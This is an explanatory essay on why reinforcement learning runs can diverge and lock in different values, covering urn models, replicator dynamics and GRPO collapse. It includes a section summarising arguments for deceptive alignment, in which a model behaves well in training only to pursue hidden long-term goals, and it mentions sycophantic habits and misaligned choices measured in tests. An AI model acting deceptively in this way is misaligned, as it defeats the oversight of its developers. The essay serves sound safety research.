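# Why reinforcement learning can lock in different values from similar starts

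## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games and control robots, and AI companies now use it to train large language models that have already learned to predict text. A reinforcement learner learns largely from examples that its own behaviour produces, whereas most other machine learning uses examples that somebody prepared in advance.

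That circle makes it hard to know how repeatable the training is. Suppose a developer runs the same recipe twice from the same starting point, so that the two runs differ only by chance. The runs gather slightly different experience, come to behave slightly differently, and then gather experience that differs a little more. The gap may close as both runs converge on the same behaviour, or it may widen until the two systems have settled into different habits, and perhaps different values. The argument for the second outcome draws on evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on how common the others are.

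### A learner that makes its own data

A *policy* is the rule by which a learner chooses what to do in each situation. It is usually a set of probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of moving left and a 30 per cent chance of moving right in a given position. The *reward* is the number that the scoring rule gives an outcome. Training repeats three steps. The learner draws actions from its policy, the scoring rule assigns rewards to the outcomes, and the algorithm updates the policy to make actions with higher-than-usual rewards more likely. The learner then draws its next actions from the updated policy.

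For a language model, the action is a written answer. *TMS* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as learning to reproduce reference answers from a static dataset, with a target that stays fixed while the policy changes. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the changing policy. Learning from data that the current policy generated is called *on-policy learning*. Two supervised runs read the same examples, though possibly in different orders, while two on-policy runs may have no training answers in common.

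Training can be more or less on-policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared a learner that kept resampling its training answers from the current policy with one that wrote a large set of answers, trained on that frozen set for the equivalent of 50 steps, and only then wrote a new one. Fresh data was the main reason the method succeeded, ahead of any refinement of the objective. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep training on answers from the current policy.

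A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial settings of the network, the order of the tasks and the actions drawn from the policy. When runs differ only in their seeds, any difference in their results is due to chance, and it can be large. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows three runs of one standard method on a simulated running task to illustrate how identical conditions can yield qualitatively different behaviour. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three language-model runs with an identical reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed. Three seeds are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but a single run can evidently mislead researchers about how a reward affects behaviour.

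A small example shows how a difference can start. A model must name a prime number between 4 and 10. The two right answers, 5 and 7, each earn a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. At first the model gives 5 and 7 equally often, with an occasional mistake. Suppose it holds a score for each answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores, and an answer's score rises by 0.1 each time it is rewarded. Each training step draws eight answers. In one run, the first eight happen to be five 5s, two 7s and a mistake. The score for 5 rises by 0.5 and the score for 7 by 0.2, which makes 5 about 1.35 times as likely as 7 (e to the power 0.3). In another run, the first eight are two 5s, five 7s and a mistake, so 7 becomes about 1.35 times as likely as 5. If the next batch again has seven correct answers, the first run will on average produce about four 5s and three 7s, and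 so reward 5 more often again, even though the two answers are equally good.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, worked out the general rule for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each answer against the average of its batch. Take two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected change in log(p₁/p₂) over one step is

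η · A · K · (p₁ − p₂),

where η is the size of the learning step, K the number of answers drawn, and A the bonus that all correct answers share. When the two probabilities are equal, the expected change is zero. Real batches seldom split evenly, however (eight correct answers divide four and four only 27 per cent of the time), and once a gap exists the expected change widens it. An answer whose probability falls well below 1/K rarely comes up at all, and an answer that never comes up earns no reward.

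Lochab and colleagues then ran the process in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. In all five random seeds, one correct answer crowded out the other two. One answer won three times and the others won once each, though five seeds are too few to show much more than that the winner varied. When the correct answers instead started with shares of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, the one with the largest share won every time, so chance picked the winner only when the starting shares were equal.

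*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports the same drift in a larger toy model. Two groups of 20 correct answers had equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, but their probabilities diverged during training, generally by more when batches were small. The probabilities stayed equal in a calculation without sampling noise. In a wider set of 900 runs, some of which began with one group larger than the other, 92.4 per cent had a group that dropped below an average of one answer per batch within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6 per cent of those runs recovered over the next 200 updates.

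### Payoffs, equilibria and basins

Game theory has its own names for many of these ideas. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates a player's *payoff* with a learner's reward and a player's strategy with a learner's policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a *strict equilibrium* if any player who did so would do worse.

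The stag hunt is the standard small example. Two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes two to catch, and a hare, which takes one. One hunter's payoffs are these:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 1 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Against a stag hunter, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. Against a hare hunter, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag yields 1. The game therefore has two strict equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. This makes it a *coordination game*, which has several strict equilibria because each option is the best choice when the others choose it too. Both hunters would do better hunting stag, but a pair hunting hare keeps doing so because whoever switches first drops from 3 to 1. More broadly, Garrido-Merchán contrasts a single learner that keeps improving its policy against a fixed environment,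 which has one stopping point (apart from ties between equally good policies), with several learners that adapt to one another, which may have many stopping points with different returns. Much depends on which of these cases the training of one model resembles.

What the hunters end up hunting depends on what they first expect of each other. Suppose each believes that the other will hunt stag with probability q. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, while hunting hare always has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only when q is above 2/3. Hunters who learn to choose the option with the higher expected payoff will settle on stag if q starts above 2/3 and on hare if it starts below. Each of these ranges is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning, without noise, leads to a given stable state.

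Other payoffs put the boundary elsewhere. Garrido-Merchán uses a game where players get 3 for matching on one option, 1 for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch, which puts the boundary at 1/4. Two simulated players each started with a belief of 0.49 that the other would choose the better option, then responded to the other's past choices. Over 20,000 steps, they played the better option more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The two hunters would have ended up hunting hares from the same starting belief. Evolutionary game theory usually describes movement inside a basin with the replicator equation, in which a behaviour's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

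Learning is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's position is the current policy, the valley floors are the stable behaviours, and each valley, up to the ridge between them, is a basin. Two balls that start close together on the same slope come to rest in the same place, but two that start equally close on opposite sides of the ridge end up in different valleys. Noise is like shaking the ground, and only hard shaking can throw a settled ball into the other valley.

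The model that names primes does not quite fit this description. When it always answers 5, it would earn the same reward by switching to 7, so its habit is not a strict equilibrium. Lochab and colleagues prove that the reward does not push the model away from any mixture of correct answers. Runs diverge because of chance differences in sampling, which each update amplifies. Separate stable equilibria can form when the reward depends on what the model already tends to do. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses a model rewarded for agreeing with itself and proves that almost every training path converges to one of several stable equilibria.

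### What counts as a learned value

*Learned values* are the dispositions that decide what a trained system favours across situations, including ones it was not trained on. (They differ from "value" as a technical term in reinforcement learning, which means the future reward a learner can expect from a situation.) A score on the training task is a poor guide to these dispositions, because systems with different dispositions can earn the same score. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning could highly reward the behaviour of three different kinds of system: one that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a bundle of habits tied to particular contexts, and one with some almost arbitrary long-term goal.

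Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such dispositions in simple agents. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object in a small maze, such as a red cross, and then placed it in mazes that held two objects, such as a blue cross and a red ring. The training reward had never ranked the objects in such pairs. For each of 276 pairs, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

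Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and used those scores to predict, with about 90 per cent accuracy, which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. Each agent's choices followed a fairly consistent ranking, in which shape tended to matter more than colour. An agent that later trained on a second object kept part of its preference for the first. If the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the final ranking markedly.

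These are values in a thin sense, and we need not assume that a maze agent cares about crosses. The experiment is good evidence that training can give agents preferences that the reward never specified. But because the agents differed in their tasks and task order as well as their random seeds, it doesn't show whether chance alone can make those preferences vary.

### The argument in four premises

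The argument runs as follows.

1. The learner's behaviour determines the data it learns from.
2. Training has more than one stable behaviour.
3. Noise is too weak, or training too short, to carry a run from one stable behaviour to another.
4. The stable behaviours express different values and not only different styles.

Hence similar starts can end in lasting differences of value.

Reinforcement learning can lock in different values from similar starts, but how often it does depends on how close typical starts are to a boundary between basins. They may not be close, since in the toy model of Lochab and colleagues a modest tilt was enough to make the same answer win all five runs.

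A model's behaviour affects the data it later trains on, and this feedback amplifies small differences between runs. Without it, an odd early batch would be one among thousands, and its influence would tend to fade. But even amplified differences would eventually disappear if every run settled into the same behaviour, so the argument also needs several stable behaviours.

The effect of noise depends on how long the run lasts. Game theorists call a random departure from the learning rule's choice a *mutation*. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is exploration, in which the learner sometimes tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. If every action keeps some chance of being tried, a long enough run will cross any ridge, and the starting point may stop mattering. The theory of stochastic stability identifies the states in which the process still spends a positive share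 of its time in the long run as mutations become very rare. In the stag hunt that state is typically the hare equilibrium, because hare is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to an opponent who plays each option half the time (3 against an average of 2.5). But real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so *lock-in* here means that a run has a negligible chance of leaving its current state in the training that remains, even if a longer run might leave it.

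A difference in behaviour between two runs counts as a difference in values only if it affects what the systems favour in new situations. Differences in style are easier to illustrate. The informal post *speculation on path dependance in large language models*, which its author labels highly speculative, describes a model that writes ten answers, two of which are correct and happen to use British spelling. The update reinforces the spelling along with the correctness, so the next batch contains more British spelling, and the process repeats until training ends. Two runs could differ permanently in this way without anyone having reason to mind. There would be more reason for concern if the early correct answers happened to share a habit of telling users what they wish to hear, and if that habit carried over to conversations unlike any in training.

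## Path dependence and what it is confused with

Training runs can end up different for reasons other than feedback between behaviour and data. *Path dependence* means that the final outcome depends on the order and accidents of what came before. More precisely, let h and h′ be two early histories that could both occur from the same starting point under the same rules. The process is path-dependent if the final outcome X has different probabilities after each, so that P(X | h) ≠ P(X | h′). The larger the difference, the stronger the path dependence.

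In *Path Dependence*, an essay for political scientists, Page (2006) separates the effect of history on the next outcome from its effect on the long-run pattern. For example, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns holding a seat in Parliament. Who came next depended on who had just served, but over the long run each man held the seat about equally often. Page also reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters, not just the number of each kind. Writers on machine learning usually use the term more broadly.

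### Two urns

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. The first ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and a black, so the chance of another red is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin. The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does each of the other two orders of two reds and a black. After three draws, every possible number of reds from zero to three is equally likely.

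The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard theorem that, with this starting point, all final shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The early draws matter most. The theorem implies that red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority if the first ball drawn is red, and 94 per cent if the first three are. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, the final share has about a 95 per cent chance of lying within three percentage points of 50 per cent.

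The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns to explain how one of two equally good technologies can take over a market. In the version with stronger than proportional reinforcement, the chance that the next ball is red is

x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α),

where x is the current share of red and α is greater than 1. (Setting α to 1 gives the Pólya urn.) Take α = 2 and start again with one ball of each colour. The first ball is red with probability 1/2, but after one red the chance of another is now 4/5, and after two it is 9/10. Three reds in a row have probability 0.36.

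| Reds in the first three draws | Pólya urn | Arthur's urn, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 36% |

In the long run, one colour takes over completely. With α = 2, there is a 54 per cent chance that the first colour drawn is the only colour ever drawn. Milder rules can have a similar effect. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, describes a market in which one product ends up with a monopoly because each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers, at least three, what they bought and copies the majority.

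Franchini's general formula explains the difference between the urns. If π(x) is the chance of adding a red ball when the share of red is x, and the urn holds n balls, the expected change in the share is (π(x) − x)/(n + 1). In the Pólya urn π(x) equals x, so the expected change is always zero and no share is more stable than another. In Arthur's urn with α = 2, a share of 0.6 gives π(x) = 0.69, so the share is expected to rise, and a share of 0.4 is expected to fall by the same amount. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, proved for a wide class of such urns that the share converges to one of the stable points. In Arthur's urn these are 0 and 1, with basins of attraction that meet at one half. The GRPO formula of Lochab and colleagues resembles Arthur's urn because the more probable of two equally correct answers is expected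 to gain probability.

Reinforcement need not produce path dependence. Suppose someone returns each drawn ball with 1,000 more of its own colour and one of the other. The share of red always tends to one half, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. The one ball of the other colour slightly favours whichever colour is in the minority, and over unlimited draws that is enough to even out the shares. Page makes a similar point about cars. Petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from growing use, but petrol cars benefited so much more that they would probably have won in almost every rerun of history.

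### Variance, sensitivity, clusters and lock-in

Variance between runs is the spread of final results when only chance differs. Path dependence can cause it, but so can late noise. If someone draws a thousand times from a half-red urn, putting each ball back without adding any, the colour of the last ball varies from run to run even though the first 999 draws have no effect on it. Trained models may likewise differ between runs because of the last few training batches.

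Path dependence can also exist with hardly any variance. Arthur's urn with α = 2, started with 90 red balls and 10 black, will almost always end nearly all red, but adding 200 black balls early on would usually reverse the result. Franchini gives a human example of such a head start from van de Rijt's experiments, which showed people how many earlier participants had picked each of two answers. Starting one answer with about 110 votes to 10 narrowed the range of paths its share could take. A language model that begins reinforcement learning with strong habits may be in a similar position.

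A process is sensitive to its setup if a small change to the rules or starting point changes the outcome. Resetting a thermostat changes a room's final temperature, but the temperatures along the way don't affect it. Page draws a related contrast between path dependence and chaos theory, which deals with deterministic systems where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different future. Early accidents in a path-dependent process change the odds of each outcome without determining which one occurs.

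Path dependence also does not require outcomes to fall into distinct clusters. The Pólya urn produces a continuous spread of final shares, while Arthur's urn produces two clusters. Clusters can also exist where history is irrelevant. For example, each toss of a coin gives heads or tails, and earlier tosses do not affect which.

Lock-in depends on how much time is left. Under the Ergodic Theorem, which Page cites, history cannot affect the long-run pattern of a process with finitely many states, unchanging rules, and some route from every state to every other. But the long run may be too distant to matter. In the urn that gains 1,000 balls of one colour and one of the other, halving an expected imbalance would take more than 10^150 times as many balls as the urn already held. The infinite process has no path dependence in its final share, but any run a person could carry out would stay near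 its early share. Conversely, if every run of a process locks into the same state, there is lock-in but no difference between runs for history to explain.

### Path dependence in machine learning

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They treat it as a bundle of properties that may vary separately, which amount to these questions:

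- How much do final models differ when only the seed changes?
- How much do they differ when two laboratories use broadly the same method but implement it differently?
- Do the differences form a spectrum or a few clusters? (For example, models might answer five related reasoning questions with all "yes" or all "no", and never a mixture.)
- Are the clusters stable, so that a small nudge fades while a large one moves the model to another cluster for good?
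- Does a model halfway through training predict the final one?
- How much can a small early intervention, such as a few special examples, change the result?
- Do the *circuits* that form early, meaning the parts of the network that carry out particular computations, survive to the end?
- Can a researcher tell which of two solutions is likelier by inspecting them, without retracing the order in which training builds them?

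At maximum path dependence, the early circuits vary between runs, are never deleted, and largely determine the final model. At minimum path dependence, similar runs reach the same result, and late training often replaces early circuits with better ones. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties at each extreme tend to go together, but they don't prove it or say which extreme is closer to the truth. The urns are a reason for caution about assuming that the properties go together. In both Pólya's urn and Arthur's, the share halfway through a run predicts the final share well, but the final shares of different runs form clusters only in Arthur's.

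High path dependence would make checks during training more useful. Suppose researchers could only confirm that a model answers questions honestly while the model is still fairly simple. If the important circuits persist, the result will probably still hold for the finished model. Early interventions would also be more likely to last, although Hebbar and Hubinger worry that some would only add "shallow patches" that later training removes. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the circuits could invalidate the check and undo the intervention.

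The drawback is that a laboratory copying another's safe training recipe might have to match it very closely, since a minor difference in implementation could lead to a model with different values. Hebbar and Hubinger see one possible consolation, which is that a careless copy will fail to produce a capable model at all if capabilities are just as sensitive to the recipe as values are.

A commenter on the post expected that the path dependence that matters for safety would come mainly from models influencing their own training data or feedback, which happens by default in reinforcement learning but not when a model learns to predict existing text. This is a good reason to expect more path dependence from reinforcement learning, but path dependence can also occur with fixed data. Another commenter trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then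 removed the penalty. The network learned a different boundary between categories than a network trained without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 steps.

That commenter added that almost every random start could lead to one result while a simple nudge led to another, even if chance alone would produce the second result only once in a quadrillion runs. Someone else accepted the example but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference to ordinary runs. The disagreement is mostly about how to define the term. A developer who wants to know whether two seeds will yield the same values needs to know how often each result occurs in ordinary runs, while one planning an early intervention needs to know what a deliberate nudge can do.

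### Two cases for deceptive alignment

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim of its own. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares such a model with two kinds of aligned model. One has the developers' goal built in, and the other aims at whatever the developers want. All three behave equally well in training, so Hubinger asks which of them training is likely to produce, first assuming high path dependence and then low.

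When path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends on how many steps lead to it and how much each step improves performance. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. Turning these into exactly the right goal takes many corrections, each with a smaller benefit than the last. Directing the model towards what the developers want also takes a lot of work, because the model may settle on the first similar target it finds.

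Hubinger thinks the route to deception is shorter. Once a model understands its training, the only kind of change it still needs is for its rough substitutes to become long-term goals. The model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards so that it can pursue those goals later, and its performance improves at once. After that, which goal the model has no longer affects the reward, so training has almost no tendency to change it. Two runs could therefore both produce deceptive models but lock in different goals, depending on what each had picked up early.

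With low path dependence, similar runs converge on the same solution, and Hubinger considers how simple and how fast each candidate is. Simplicity favours deception because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, while a sincere model has to specify a complicated goal or a reliable way of finding it. Speed counts against deception because a deceptive model must keep working out what its trainers want. Hubinger gives speed less weight because the smallest networks able to fit their data tend to perform badly on new data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought deception was the default whether path dependence was high or low.

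Both cases rest on strong assumptions. Hubinger supposes training so varied that only a model that fully understands the intended goal can do well. He concedes that other routes exist, that researchers understand few of the biases that shape training, and that real models will probably be a mixture. In the high case, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. If the right goal is simple enough to learn before the model understands its training, deception brings no advantage. In the low case, the large number of possible deceptive goals matters only if training favours solutions that are simple in Hubinger's sense. He says the argument barely changes when a model's actions affect its later training, but if the commenter is right about that influence, it helps determine which case applies.

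### Tests of whether early interventions last

Recent experiments have tested persistence directly, mostly with interventions much larger than a chance difference between seeds. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. On questions about such situations, this model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for a model trained without the added documents. After both models went through the same further training, which included safety examples, the rates were 9 and 34 per cent with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

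Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems initially raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent, but after the further training that model did better than the one without added documents. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, so an intervention need not come at the beginning. Their error bars cover variation between prompt wordings but not between repeated training runs, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

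Later training also affects whether a value lasts. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested models that had acquired compassion towards animals midway through training. Helpfulness training afterwards weakened that compassion, while coding training preserved it, and the pattern held across two datasets and two training methods.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the choice of method. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and used supervised fine-tuning to produce eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. They then trained each version further on eleven different mixtures of the two parties' opinions.

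A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the original leaning in every case. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one given answer over another, preserved more of it. A balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to restore balance. When the further training included GRPO, some models stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture. This is probably because GRPO learns from differences in reward, and a model that nearly always picks the same option produces hardly any. The GRPO result supports the commenter's view of reinforcement learning, although the DPO results show that a leaning can also persist under training on fixed data.

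Models with similar final leanings could still differ because of their history. Liu and colleagues tried to override the preferences of Republican-leaning models without retraining them. The attempt flipped 10 per cent of answers from models that had been neutral after their first stage, but only 2 per cent from models that had leaned Republican all along. Final scores varied within each group, so part of the gap may be due to how strongly the models leaned at the end.

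### Path dependence as a choice

Another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post questioned the idea of a high or low path-dependence "world". The commenter argued that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, so developers can choose which kind they want. Someone agreed in a reply that this choice is an important place to intervene.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues support this, since the same starting model kept or lost its leaning depending on the training method. The order of methods also mattered. In models that started neutral, GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated an imbalance of opinion in the data more than DPO followed by GRPO did. An example from Hubinger's talk also supports the point. Some networks do arithmetic badly for a long time and then suddenly learn the exact rule, which Hubinger took as evidence of low path dependence. An audience member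 reported that this doesn't happen without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

The choice of training method can involve a trade-off. In Liu and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, gave the most predictable control over a model's leaning, but both were also among the methods that most exaggerated any imbalance in the data.

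## How reinforcement learning follows the replicator equation

Whether an early lead lasts depends partly on how a training method turns rewards into changes in the policy. One of the simplest methods follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. If a policy chooses option i with probability p_i, and that option earns an average reward of r_i, the equation is

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄),

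where t is training time and r̄ is the policy's average reward, the sum of p_j r_j over all options. An above-average option gains faster the more probability it already has. In a game, r_i changes as the other players learn. For a single model with a fixed scoring rule, it stays constant.

The equation has a simple consequence for ties. Dividing by p_i gives the growth rate of log p_i, and subtracting the rate for option j gives

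d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j.

If two options earn the same reward, the right-hand side is zero, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes.

### Deriving the equation from Cross's rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a learning rule that needs no scores or gradients. The learner picks an option at random from its policy, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and then changes the probabilities:

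- the chosen option goes from p to p + θr(1 − p)
- every other option goes from p to p − θrp

Here θ is the step size. Suppose a model has three strategies for a problem. Strategies A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. If θ is 0.1 and the model tries A, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. If it tries C, the probabilities stay the same.

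To find the expected change in p_i, weight each possible update by its chance of happening. The learner picks option i with probability p_i and raises it, or picks some other option j with probability p_j and lowers it:

E[Δp_i] = p_i · θr_i(1 − p_i) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j · θr_j p_i = θ p_i (r_i − r̄).

This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. In the example, A is expected to gain 0.1 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.015 per step.

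The last stage is to shrink the step size θ. Training for a fixed time T takes T/θ steps. The random part of each step has a variance of order θ², so the accumulated variance is of order Tθ, which vanishes as θ goes to zero. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation in the continuous-time limit. In an earlier version of the paper, they studied cases that don't meet the conditions for this result and found that the limit also contains "probability matching", a tendency to choose options in proportion to how often they are rewarded.

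*Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee precisely for a version of Cross's rule with an added mutation term. For any finite time T and any margin of error, the probability that the learner is further than that margin from the equation's solution at time T goes to zero as the step size shrinks to zero. If the solution is heading for an equilibrium that attracts all nearby policies, a learner with small enough steps will very probably get close to that equilibrium. It may not stay there, and the theorem alone does not determine the long-run behavior of a learner with a fixed step size.

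In the long run, Cross's rule can behave very differently from the replicator equation. Suppose only A and B remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal rewards. The replicator equation keeps these probabilities constant. Under Cross's rule the expected change is also zero, but each step moves the probabilities a little at random, and the movement stops only when one strategy has all the probability. The expected value of p_A × p_B shrinks by a factor of 1 − θ² per step, so it halves in about 0.69/θ² steps, or roughly 6,900 steps when θ is 0.01. Because these random changes favour neither strategy, A takes over in 60 per cent of runs and B in 40 per cent.

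### Two kinds of policy gradient

Most modern methods adjust scores instead of changing probabilities directly. In a softmax policy, like that of the model that named primes, the probability of option i is proportional to e to the power of its score, z_i. A policy gradient method moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward fastest. For a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient gives

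dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄).

The log of the ratio p_i/p_j is just z_i − z_j. For two correct strategies that both earn 1, it therefore changes at the rate

(p_A − p_B)(1 − r̄).

The more common strategy's lead grows even though the rewards are equal, because the factor p_i enters the update twice. The model tries common strategies more often, and a given change in score changes a common strategy's probability by more.

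The *natural gradient* removes one of those factors. It measures a step's size by how much the policy's probabilities change, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how much the scores change. The resulting rule, dz_i/dt = r_i − r̄, gives the replicator equation again. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) both draw this distinction. The latter uses the replicator form because it is easy to solve, but describes it as an idealised simplification of standard policy gradient updates.

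In the three-strategy example, r̄ starts at 0.5. The natural gradient initially raises the scores of A and B at the same rate, 0.5. The ordinary gradient raises A's score faster, at a rate of 0.15 compared with 0.10 for B. The table shows the results of both rules as the model improves.

| Chance of a correct answer | Replicator equation: A and B | Ordinary gradient: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
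| 84% | 0.51 and 0.34 | 0.56 and 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.57 and 0.38 | 0.70 and 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.59 and 0.40 | 0.82 and 0.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| In the limit | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 and 0 |

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* uses a change of variables, v_i = e^(−z_i), that makes the last column easy to calculate. Under the ordinary gradient, v_i changes at the rate −(r_i − r̄)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A and B earn the same reward, so v_A and v_B fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. If the scores start as the logs of the probabilities, v_A starts at 3.33 and v_B at 5. When v_A has fallen to zero, v_B has fallen only to 1.67, so A's score grows without limit while B's levels off.

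Two outcomes that earn equal reward may not both survive training. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same log-ratio rule and argue that collapse onto one outcome follows from maximising average reward itself, so better exploration would only delay it. They describe the leader's advantage as growing exponentially, but with right-or-wrong rewards it grows more slowly, because the factor 1 − r̄ shrinks as mistakes become rare. In the example, the ratio of A to B eventually grows only with the square root of training time. A run that stops at 99 per cent accuracy would still use B about one time in six.

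Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Common outcomes then lose their double advantage, and the policy has a resting point where probabilities are proportional to rewards. In the example, A and B would each end at 0.5. They tested the correction on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

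Common strategies have an advantage because of on-policy sampling, where the learner trains on answers it samples itself. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares two ways of training a softmax policy on two correct answers. With on-policy sampling, each answer's current probability scales its update. That scaling disappears if the learner instead maximises the likelihood of both answers from a fixed set, and the two probabilities end up equal.

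Researchers disagree about which equation fits GRPO. In Lochab and colleagues' formula, as with the ordinary gradient, the more common of two correct answers pulls further ahead. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as keeping the ratio between correct answers roughly constant, as the replicator equation does, but with nothing to protect that ratio from random drift. The paper predicts winner-take-all collapse for STaR, a method that retrains a model on its own correct answers. Under either account of GRPO, diversity among correct answers is at risk, but steady amplification favours the early leader in every run, while with random drift a different answer sometimes wins.

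### Strategy collapse in language models

Two studies from October 2026 looked for this collapse in language models trained with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. It is hard to decide when two correct answers count as different strategies, because a model can word the same solution in many ways.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided the difficulty by choosing problems where the checking program can also identify the strategy. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem: colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a Python function that returns factors, solving an algebra problem step by step, and choosing ingredients that meet dietary constraints. For arithmetic, two answers count as the same strategy if they perform the same calculation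 apart from the order of terms. For graph colouring, each valid colouring is its own strategy. The measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different strategies.

The experiments used models with 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with five seeds for each condition. Each run made eight passes through 384 problems and drew 16 answers per problem. For the largest model, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of three training methods and the five kinds of problem. Under GRPO and a close variant, Dr. GRPO, average diversity fell by about 99 per cent in the smallest model and by 51 to 65 per cent in the other two. Before training, the largest model could solve 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22.

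d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers per problem for graph colouring and ingredient choice, and found that diversity had fallen in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs, regardless of seed. In the smallest model, neither 50 per cent more training nor more random sampling afterwards restored much of the lost diversity.

Their remedy is to store one example of each correct strategy the model finds and keep training on all the stored examples with equal weight. A strategy then survives even if the model stops producing it. In the smallest model, this raised average diversity from 0.004 to 0.376 and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 44 to 75 per cent. Training took only about 2 per cent longer. When the researchers instead weighted strategies by how often the model produced them, the model found about 0.3 fewer extra strategies per problem in eight attempts.

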